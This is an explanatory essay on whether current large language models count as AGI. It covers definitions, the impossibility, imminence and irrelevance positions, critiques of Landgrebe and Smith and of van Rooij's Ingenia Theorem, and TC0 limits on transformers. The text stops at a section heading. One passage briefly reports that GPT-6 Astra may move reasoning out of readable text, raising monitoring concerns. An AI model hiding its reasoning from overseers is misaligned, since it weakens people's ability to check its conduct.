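# Are Current Large Language Models Artificial General Intelligence? The Positions of Impossibility, Imminence and Irrelevance

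## What is being asked: AGI, language models and the three positions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with broad cognitive ability at about human level. Researchers disagree about how broad that ability must be and how close to human level. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Some researchers think such models cannot become AGI. Others think they already are AGI or will lead to it within a few years, and a third group thinks the answer matters little.

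### How a language model works

An LLM's software splits text into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and converts each one into a list of numbers. The transformer, the network design behind almost all current LLMs, passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". A second operation then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again to choose the next one.

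The network computes $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. During the first stage of training, an algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make $-\log p$ for the token that actually came next as small as possible on average. The network acquires grammar and geography, which nobody programs in, because they help with prediction. For example, a model that has stored the capital of Peru makes smaller errors on sentences about Lima.

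A network at this stage continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of instructions with good replies and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, people or an automatic checker score them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The method works best where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests. Critics often call LLMs next-word predictors, which accurately describes the form of their output and the first stage of training, but later stages reward getting the task right. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, and what a model picks up in a conversation lasts only while it remains in the input, unless other software saves it.

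A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of sequential steps for every token, whether that token is a comma or the answer to a hard calculation. Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers, loosens this restriction. Each token written goes back in as input, so a longer chain gives the model more steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may loosen the restriction in another way. According to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026), reports suggest that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which moves part of the reasoning out of readable text and into the network's internal numbers. Designs of this kind generally pass those numbers through the same layers several times. If the reports are right, arguments that rest on a fixed number of layers may not apply to Astra.

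People rarely use a language model on its own. They usually use it through a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The model writes a request, for example to search the web or run a program, and the harness carries it out and returns the result as new text. This repeats until the task is finished. The harness can change results a great deal, so a claim about what a model can or cannot do is often a claim about the model and its harness together. Business Standard reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

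The leading systems at the start of December 2026 come from a small number of companies, and most are only weeks old. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for verified organisations. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Google, which already had Gemini 4 Argon, added Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. These dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technology blog's compilation of the companies' announcements. Amar Ujala's Hindi newspaper report *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts twelve new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November.

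### How the term AGI spread and changed

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a little-noticed 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

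The term came into general use independently of Gubrud's article. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007. Goertzel asked friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. He saw two drawbacks in the alternative, "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair name for a program like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played excellent chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, which John Searle had put forward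 in order to attack it. Goertzel was not entirely happy with "general" either, since no real system is good at everything.

For these early users, AGI was a research programme outside the mainstream, and the human level was an intermediate stage. Companies then adopted AGI as a goal. OpenAI put the term into its Charter in 2018, and it has since entered contracts. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe leaked documents under which OpenAI would have to generate $100 billion in profit before it could declare AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on that declaration. They point out that such a threshold can reward delay or vagueness even when nothing technical has changed. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published principles that shifted the emphasis from a future AGI towards present concerns, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its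 mission* (2026) noted. OpenAI's *our principles* still refers to working with "other AGI efforts".

Over time, the term AGI came to imply greater ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all cognitive areas. Agüera y Arcas wants to distinguish generality, the range of things a system can do, from level, how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first LLMs wrote clumsily, but a user could ask them for almost anything that fits into text. People who measure only generality will therefore say that AGI arrived years ago, while those who also require expert performance may say that it has not arrived yet.

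### Four definitions

The most mathematical definition is that of Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They began with an informal sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a numerical reward. Chess can be an environment, and so can a game of guessing how many of two coins will land heads. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

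$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the sum stays finite and they don't need to discount distant rewards. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to build in Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, which they regard as part of intelligent behaviour.

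Suppose there are only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits (weight 1/8) and one with 10 bits (weight 1/1024). A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. An agent that earns half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625, or 64 times as much. Because simple environments carry more weight, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

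This definition ranks agents by intelligence, but it cannot by itself determine whether an LLM is AGI, because it sets no threshold for human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would score, and they suggested that humans might not score especially high, because so much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses. In addition, $K$ is not computable, so researchers can only approximate $\Upsilon$ for any interesting system.

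A more practical definition comes from OpenAI, whose Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must work without a person directing each step, and it must do better than humans, not merely as well. It need not do so at all work, and the labour market determines which work counts. Morris and colleagues like the focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it, but they object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They also note that economic value appears only after deployment, which law or custom may block for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work.

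Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid in place of a single threshold for AGI. One axis is performance, measured against adults who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, which is either narrow or general. A general system must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. To be rated at a given performance level, it must reach that level on most of the tasks, though it may do much better on some.

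| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none |
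| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | none |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none; this cell is superintelligence |

The right-hand column records judgements from September 2023, several generations of models ago. Morris and colleagues put the calculator at level 0 because they do not count it as AI. Their example of a superhuman narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They grade autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent. A system could therefore count as AGI on their grid while remaining under close human control, but the Charter's definition of AGI requires autonomy.

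The grid's makers acknowledged its largest gap: they did not say which tasks a system must master or what share of them would be enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also finds that the way human percentiles are converted to levels needs to be specified further. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to a generality axis with only two values and propose five. A later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), builds on the grid with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

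The fourth definition, the one most people have in mind, is a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. It does not require physical skills, autonomy, deployment or superiority to humans. Morris and colleagues attribute to Legg and Goertzel the idea of a machine able to do the cognitive tasks "that people can typically do", and Fletcher and Khan quote Google's version, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The standard depends heavily on which human is meant. One ordinary adult is a far lower standard than the best specialist in each field, because no individual can do almost everything that some human can do, such as translating Hungarian, proving theorems and drafting a will. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a related proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard.

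These differences can change whether a system counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues placed other people's definitions on their own grid. They put the view that the LLMs of 2023 were already AGI at level 1, Legg's definition, which refers to cognitive tasks, at level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter nearer level 4. Two people could agree on every test result for a level 3 system and still disagree about whether it is AGI if one used Legg's definition and the other used the Charter's.

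### The three positions

The impossibility position is the view that AGI cannot be reached. The broad form is that no computer could have general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of this long before LLMs existed. The narrow form is that transformer language models cannot have general intelligence, either because of mathematical limits on what they can compute or because they lack abilities it requires, such as retaining what they learn from experience.

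The imminence position is the view that current LLMs are already AGI (the arrival claim) or will lead to it within a few years (the near-term claim). Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the arrival claim in 2023, arguing that LLMs could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, have since made it about newer models. As Johnson explains in the university's account, they do not require superintelligence, and they weigh increasingly demanding kinds of evidence instead of relying on one decisive test. Company leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have made similar statements, though OpenAI did not formally make the claim when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

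The irrelevance position is the view that little of importance depends on whether a system is called AGI. People who hold it prefer to ask what a particular system can do, who uses it and what effects it has. In *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that the field should not make AGI its guiding aim. Morris and colleagues share part of this outlook, since they prefer a series of levels to a single threshold, but they still think the concept is worth defining because goals, forecasts and worries about risk already refer to it.

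The first two positions contain four separate claims that need different evidence: "no computer can be AGI", "transformers cannot be AGI", "AGI is here" and "AGI is near". "No computer can be AGI" is about computation in general, so no failure of a present model could establish it. "Transformers cannot be AGI" is about one design, and it could be true even if a different design succeeded next year. "AGI is here" depends on what existing systems do and on where the threshold lies. "AGI is near" is a forecast, and a person can make it while agreeing that every current system falls short.

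These positions have few logical links. If no computer can be an AGI, then no transformer can, but the reverse does not follow. "No computer can" also rules out "it is here" and "it is near", provided that AGI means the same thing in each, which it often does not. Someone who accepts Searle's argument can consistently say "no computer can", meaning that no program understands anything, and "it is here", meaning that an LLM performs almost all cognitive tasks.

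Other combinations are just as consistent. A researcher who thinks that transformers have reached a dead end but that a successor is three years away holds both "transformers cannot" and "it is near". An engineer may believe that a bare transformer is too limited but that the same network could be enough with a chain of thought and a good harness. Someone may say that AGI is already here if the standard is an ordinary adult, but only near if the standard is OpenAI's Charter. Goertzel denies that current systems are AGI. He told Musser that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. But he has expected for decades that machines will surpass humans, so he also disagrees with those who say that no computer can.

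## The case that no computer can have general intelligence

Penrose based his argument that no computer can be AGI on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. According to these theorems, any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose concluded that human thought goes beyond anything a standard computer can do. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classes this as an argument about uncomputability, meaning that no program could produce the behaviour.

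Two recent arguments rest on weaker assumptions. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that a computer could run an adequate model of the brain, but deny that anyone will ever have such a model. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They claim to prove that nobody could find a suitable program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

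### Complex systems and the limits of models

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in a 2022 book. They distinguish complex systems from logic systems, whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. A complex system in their sense evolves, never settles into equilibrium, and has parts whose interactions depend on one another and on the context. It also lacks a stable phase space, meaning a fixed set of possible states. Even a very complicated machine with a million parts may not be complex in this sense.

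Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence generates.

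Faster hardware would not help, because the model is missing. One of their main examples is conversation, in which the context and the speakers' intentions keep shifting. They argue that a model of part of the brain would not be enough either, because intelligent behaviour needs the whole system. As evidence, they point to psychiatric illness and intoxication, in which a partial disturbance is enough to damage thinking.

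The argument depends mostly on its second premise, whose strength is hard to judge. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex, yet partial models of inanimate nature are good enough to design aeroplanes and predict tides. Landgrebe and Smith also describe LLMs as partial models of a complex system, and accept that these are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. The argument therefore requires a reason why partial models must always stay below the human level, which they look for in ergodicity.

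### From a losing gamble to distribution shift

A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. One person who rolls a fair die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each. For a quantity $X$ that changes over time, the condition is

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

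The left side is the average along a single history, and $E[X]$ is the average over all possible histories. The process is non-ergodic if the left side has no limit, or if it differs from $E[X]$ with positive probability. What an observer sees then depends on where the history began and what has happened in it.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$, which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. Her typical factor per round is $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$, a loss of about 5%.

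After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting sum. Their average is 1.1025, although three players in four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, someone who started with €100 and won half of them has about 52 cents, while the average over all possible players exceeds €13,000. A very small number of extremely lucky players account for that average.

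To connect this with machine learning, Landgrebe and Smith turn to the way developers judge a trained system. They measure its average error on $n$ examples,

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n},$$

where $e_i$ is the penalty for the difference between the system's answer to example $i$ and the right answer. A spam filter that misjudges 2 emails in 100 has an average error of 0.02. Developers use this figure to estimate the error on future emails, which is reasonable if future emails come from the same distribution as the examples. If fraudsters invent a new kind of message, the old figure guarantees nothing. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use.

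Landgrebe and Smith write the condition as $\mathcal{D}_1 \cup \mathcal{D}_0 \neq \mathcal{D}_0$, where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the training distribution and $\mathcal{D}_1$ the distribution in use. Read as a statement about sets of situations, it means that some situations that arise in use were absent from training. They hold that this will always be true of human intelligence and its surroundings because both are non-ergodic, so nobody can sample them adequately.

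But non-ergodicity and distribution shift are different. Suppose somebody picks at random one of two trick coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, and tosses it forever. This process is non-ergodic, because every history is all heads or all tails while the average over histories is half and half. A learner that has seen many such histories can still predict every toss after the first. Conversely, a program trained on a fair die and then used with a loaded one undergoes a distribution shift, although both dice are ergodic. Peters's gamble is also non-ergodic, and its complete rules fit into one sentence. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which in their view lack recurrent patterns.

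They could reply that human history happens only once, so a learner never sees many runs of it. That is a better argument than the gamble. The outcome then depends on how much of what a system learns from the past carries over to new situations, and ergodic theory alone cannot settle that.

### Universal approximation and the simulated brain

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough neural network can approximate it. The objection relies on a theorem that Cybenko, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, proved around 1989. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, some network with a single hidden layer differs from the function by less than $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the region. The network computes $g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b)$, where $A$, $b$ and $C$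 hold adjustable numbers and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that must not be a polynomial.

Landgrebe and Smith accept the universal approximation theorem but give three reasons why it does not undermine their case. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. It applies only to a bounded region, whereas living things face an open and shifting range of situations. And it assumes there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt. The point about training is correct and important, and most defenders of neural networks would agree with it. The doubt about stability is weaker, because a fixed function can take a person's whole history as its input, and its output may then change from one day to the next as more happens to her.

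A deeper objection comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, an idea now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The argument is that the brain is a finite physical system, so such a machine could simulate it and do whatever it does.

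Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics and that modern physics does not support it. Even if it holds, a simulation needs the right equations and a starting state. Nobody can measure the starting state of a brain, which would include the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and of surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

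The point about measurement is a good objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but a much weaker objection to building a different intelligent system. Parents produce a new intelligent being without knowing the quantum state of anyone's brain, and the child is not a copy of either of them. The last reply also sets too high a standard. A human brain predicts an open environment only partially and with many mistakes, so a perfect simulation of one would be exactly as intelligent as the person. Landgrebe and Smith say their claim covers every machine that will ever exist, but here they argue only that the models are unobtainable in practice. They need a separate argument that the models will always be unobtainable, because the size of the number $10^{26}$ does not establish this.

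### Dr. Ingenia's learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues, who are mostly cognitive scientists, dispute the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce AGI soon. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Her data on human behaviour contain no errors or bias, she can use any present or future learning method, and she knows that a suitable program exists. They argue that she would still need an impossible amount of time or data.

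They base their conclusion on computational complexity theory, which studies how the computation a problem requires grows with the size $n$ of its input. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. If $n = 100$, a computer that runs a billion steps a second would finish $n^3$ steps in a thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years to finish $2^n$ steps.

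A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to many problems for which nobody knows a tractable method, such as sudoku (Quanta Magazine, 2023). If every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved quickly (P = NP), a computer could solve enormous sudokus and break the strongest encryption. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so they are intractable if P ≠ NP. The theorem about Dr. Ingenia depends on an assumption of this sort.

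In the formal version, a situation $s$ is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and a behaviour is a shorter or longer string from a finite set $B$. For each situation, some subset $B_s$ of behaviours is human-like. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situation and behaviour as she has time for from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. She must find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit $K$, such that

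$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and $A$ has to do better by a margin $\epsilon(n)$ that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. Her method does not have to succeed every time, but its probability of success must not shrink too fast either. The program she is looking for may run quickly, so the difficulty is entirely in finding it. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

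To prove it intractable, they connect it with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special link to human thought. The task is to tell which of two things is true of samples that each pair a string of $n$ bits with a single bit, given a promise that one of them is. Either an efficient program of at most a given size predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that size predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable in general.

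Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours. The user would run the method enough times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and if it did not, there is almost certainly none. This whole procedure would be fast, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Hence no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

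Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system developers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its major abilities, such as language or reasoning. They argue that developers could not build those abilities one at a time and then combine them either, because a quick way of doing so would be a quick way of solving the whole problem. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say careful tests will expose them. Their argument is about making a mind, and they do not deny that a computer could in principle run a program equivalent to one.

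### Which distribution the proof is about

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ changes its meaning between the description of the problem and the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof depends on this broader meaning because Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on those data, in which case the proof would not reach a contradiction.

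The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. A person who plays chess nearly always makes legal moves, and people seldom write random strings of letters, so a learner can rule out many conceivable distributions in advance. Guerzhoy's example of data that would defeat a learner is behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

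He also tests the proof on other tasks. Nothing in its mathematics refers to people, so replacing "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, would give a proof that no system can learn to label them. Neural networks have done so since 2012. A similar substitution would make it intractable to learn an easy task, telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

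The proof does establish that no fast method learns every efficiently computable pattern. Computer scientists have known versions of this since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares extending this result to human behaviour with a mistake about satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. The general problem is NP-hard, but formulas in which each condition involves only two variables are easy, so anyone who wants to show that a particular formula is hard has to examine that formula.

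Van Rooij and colleagues argue that because Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions, real engineers must face a task at least as hard as hers. But while perfect data make her task easier, arbitrary distributions make it harder. Guerzhoy points out that the result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. I see no way to answer this objection within the published proof.

 The argument would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has one.

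A defender might look for human behaviour that is hard to learn, such as using pen and paper to follow an algorithm that scrambles its input. Guerzhoy answers that the training data may include the intermediate steps or the algorithm's code, which would make learning much easier. If someone withholds the key to a secret code, no learner can predict the coded messages, but we learn little about intelligence from that. He also notes that every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Networks for image recognition learn well partly because their design suits natural images. Perhaps nobody will find an equally suitable bias for general intelligence, but no theorem rules one out. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

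### Matching what a brain does without modelling it

Landgrebe and Smith argue that because nobody can model the system that produces intelligence, no computer can reproduce its behaviour. This doesn't follow if a different system can produce the same behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves point out that many different algorithms can sort a list, and that brains, computers or water pipes can carry them out. Someone who sees only the sorted list cannot tell which method produced it. Deep Blue played excellent chess without a model of a grandmaster's brain.

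Landgrebe and Smith could answer that sorting and chess have fixed rules, while conversation and everyday life do not. They would be right about this difference, and that success at chess does not show that a computer can manage the rest. But their evidence from illness and intoxication does not rule it out, because damage to the brain shows only what the brain depends on, and another system may depend on other things.

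The definition of AGI also matters, because AI-by-Learning requires human-like behaviour, whereas most definitions of AGI require ability. A system that proved theorems by methods no mathematician would use could count towards AGI despite being very unlike a human.

### Children and evolution as learners

A child learns from a limited sample of the world and, as an adult, meets situations that her childhood did not contain. Landgrebe and Smith's condition for distribution shift therefore holds for people too. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and this ability is what they mean by intelligence. But they are also materialists, so they must hold that the ability comes from some physical process, which evolution produced without first modelling a brain.

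Evolution produced intelligence, but this does not show that present training methods can do the same. Evolution had billions of years and worked on whole organisms in contact with the world. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that much practical intelligence is unconscious and could never appear in training data. These are reasons to doubt that text is enough, but they do not show that every artificial process must fail where evolution succeeded.

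The problem is more serious for van Rooij and colleagues, because they grant that cognition is computation and let Dr. Ingenia use any method. A child learns to behave in recognisably human ways by watching and listening to other people for some years. If cognition is computation, her brain runs a learning method that works for human behaviour at the scale of ordinary life. She starts with a great deal of innate structure that engineers do not know how to copy. Finding a substitute may be very difficult, but the theorem does not measure that difficulty.

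In his later paper, Guerzhoy extends the point to evolution. If physical processes cannot tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. A simpler conclusion is that producing such beings was never intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues could object that evolution created human behaviour and so did not have to imitate it. But AI developers do not have to imitate it exactly either, and when they use reinforcement learning, they reward success at a task rather than imitation.

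### Missing guarantees and actual failure

Distribution shift removes the usual guarantee that a system's future error will be close to its measured error, but the future error may still be small. A doctor who trained before a new disease appeared has no guarantee of treating it well, but her knowledge of other diseases may help her a great deal. How well a system performs depends on what it has learned and on how the new situation differs from the old ones.

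The Ingenia Theorem has a similar limit. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved that machine learning must lead to AGI, so a company that called success inevitable would be overclaiming. But a forecast that AGI is likely doesn't need such a proof. The theorem also doesn't show that existing systems fail its very low standard of beating chance. Guessing almost never produces a fitting reply to a question, because most random strings of letters are gibberish, but language models routinely produce one. Van Rooij and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems behave differently from people, but a system can do that and still perform far better than chance.

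They also write that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. That can be true of a very reliable system. With $2^{100}$ equally likely situations, a system that fails in $2^{90}$ of them is still right 99.9% of the time.

Other problems that are hard in theory have not all proved hard in practice. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post, describes how AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI, because the theory's results mainly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. The survival of encryption suggests that this claim is too strong. Some problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and whether general intelligence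 is one of them remains an open question.

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests whose material was absent from training. They argue that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens they have not met. Taken literally, this claim is already false, because almost any new paragraph is such a sequence and language models handle new paragraphs every day. A more charitable reading is that machines cannot cope with new kinds of situation. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against that reading too, but it is weaker evidence, because an unfamiliar game may still share a good deal with games in the training data.

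## Mathematical limits of transformers and what they rule out

Theorems about transformers bear more directly on the narrow impossibility claim than general arguments about computers do, because almost all current language models are transformers. Most of these theorems start from the fixed number of layers, which allows only a fixed number of sequential steps per token. A longer input adds work within each layer, since the network processes tokens in parallel, but it adds no layers. The network therefore cannot complete a calculation of 10,000 steps, each depending on the previous result, in one pass unless a shortcut exists.

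### What one pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this observation in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proving that a single pass can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0. The class is defined using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some zeros and ones into a single zero or one. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits of such gates can solve it for every input length $n$, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of $n$ and the depth, the longest path from input to output, not growing at all.

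Informally, TC0 contains the problems that a computer with enough parallel processors could solve in constant time. Telling whether more than half of a million voters said yes is one of them, because a single threshold gate can take in all the votes at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, describes the usual method of proof, which replaces each calculation inside a layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together. Attention averages numbers across many tokens, which takes threshold gates. Because the number of layers is constant, the combined circuit has constant depth.

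The theorem assumes that, for an input of $n$ tokens, the network calculates with numbers of about $\log n$ bits, up to a constant factor. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, which is enough to give every token its own number. The theorem needs some limit on precision because a single number with unlimited digits could store an entire text, and some early proofs that transformers can run any program relied on unlimited precision. Real models use a fixed precision, such as 16 or 32 bits, which restricts them further on very long inputs. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a single pass with constant precision can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class that has no threshold gates and does not include majority vote. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 bound to far higher precision than anyone could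 use in practice, so more exact arithmetic could not realistically take transformers beyond it.

Merrill and Sabharwal state three restrictions on their result. It applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may solve short versions of a hard problem. It covers only perfect solutions, although related results sometimes cover approximate ones. And it does not apply to a model that reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does when it writes more than one token.

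### Tracking five cups

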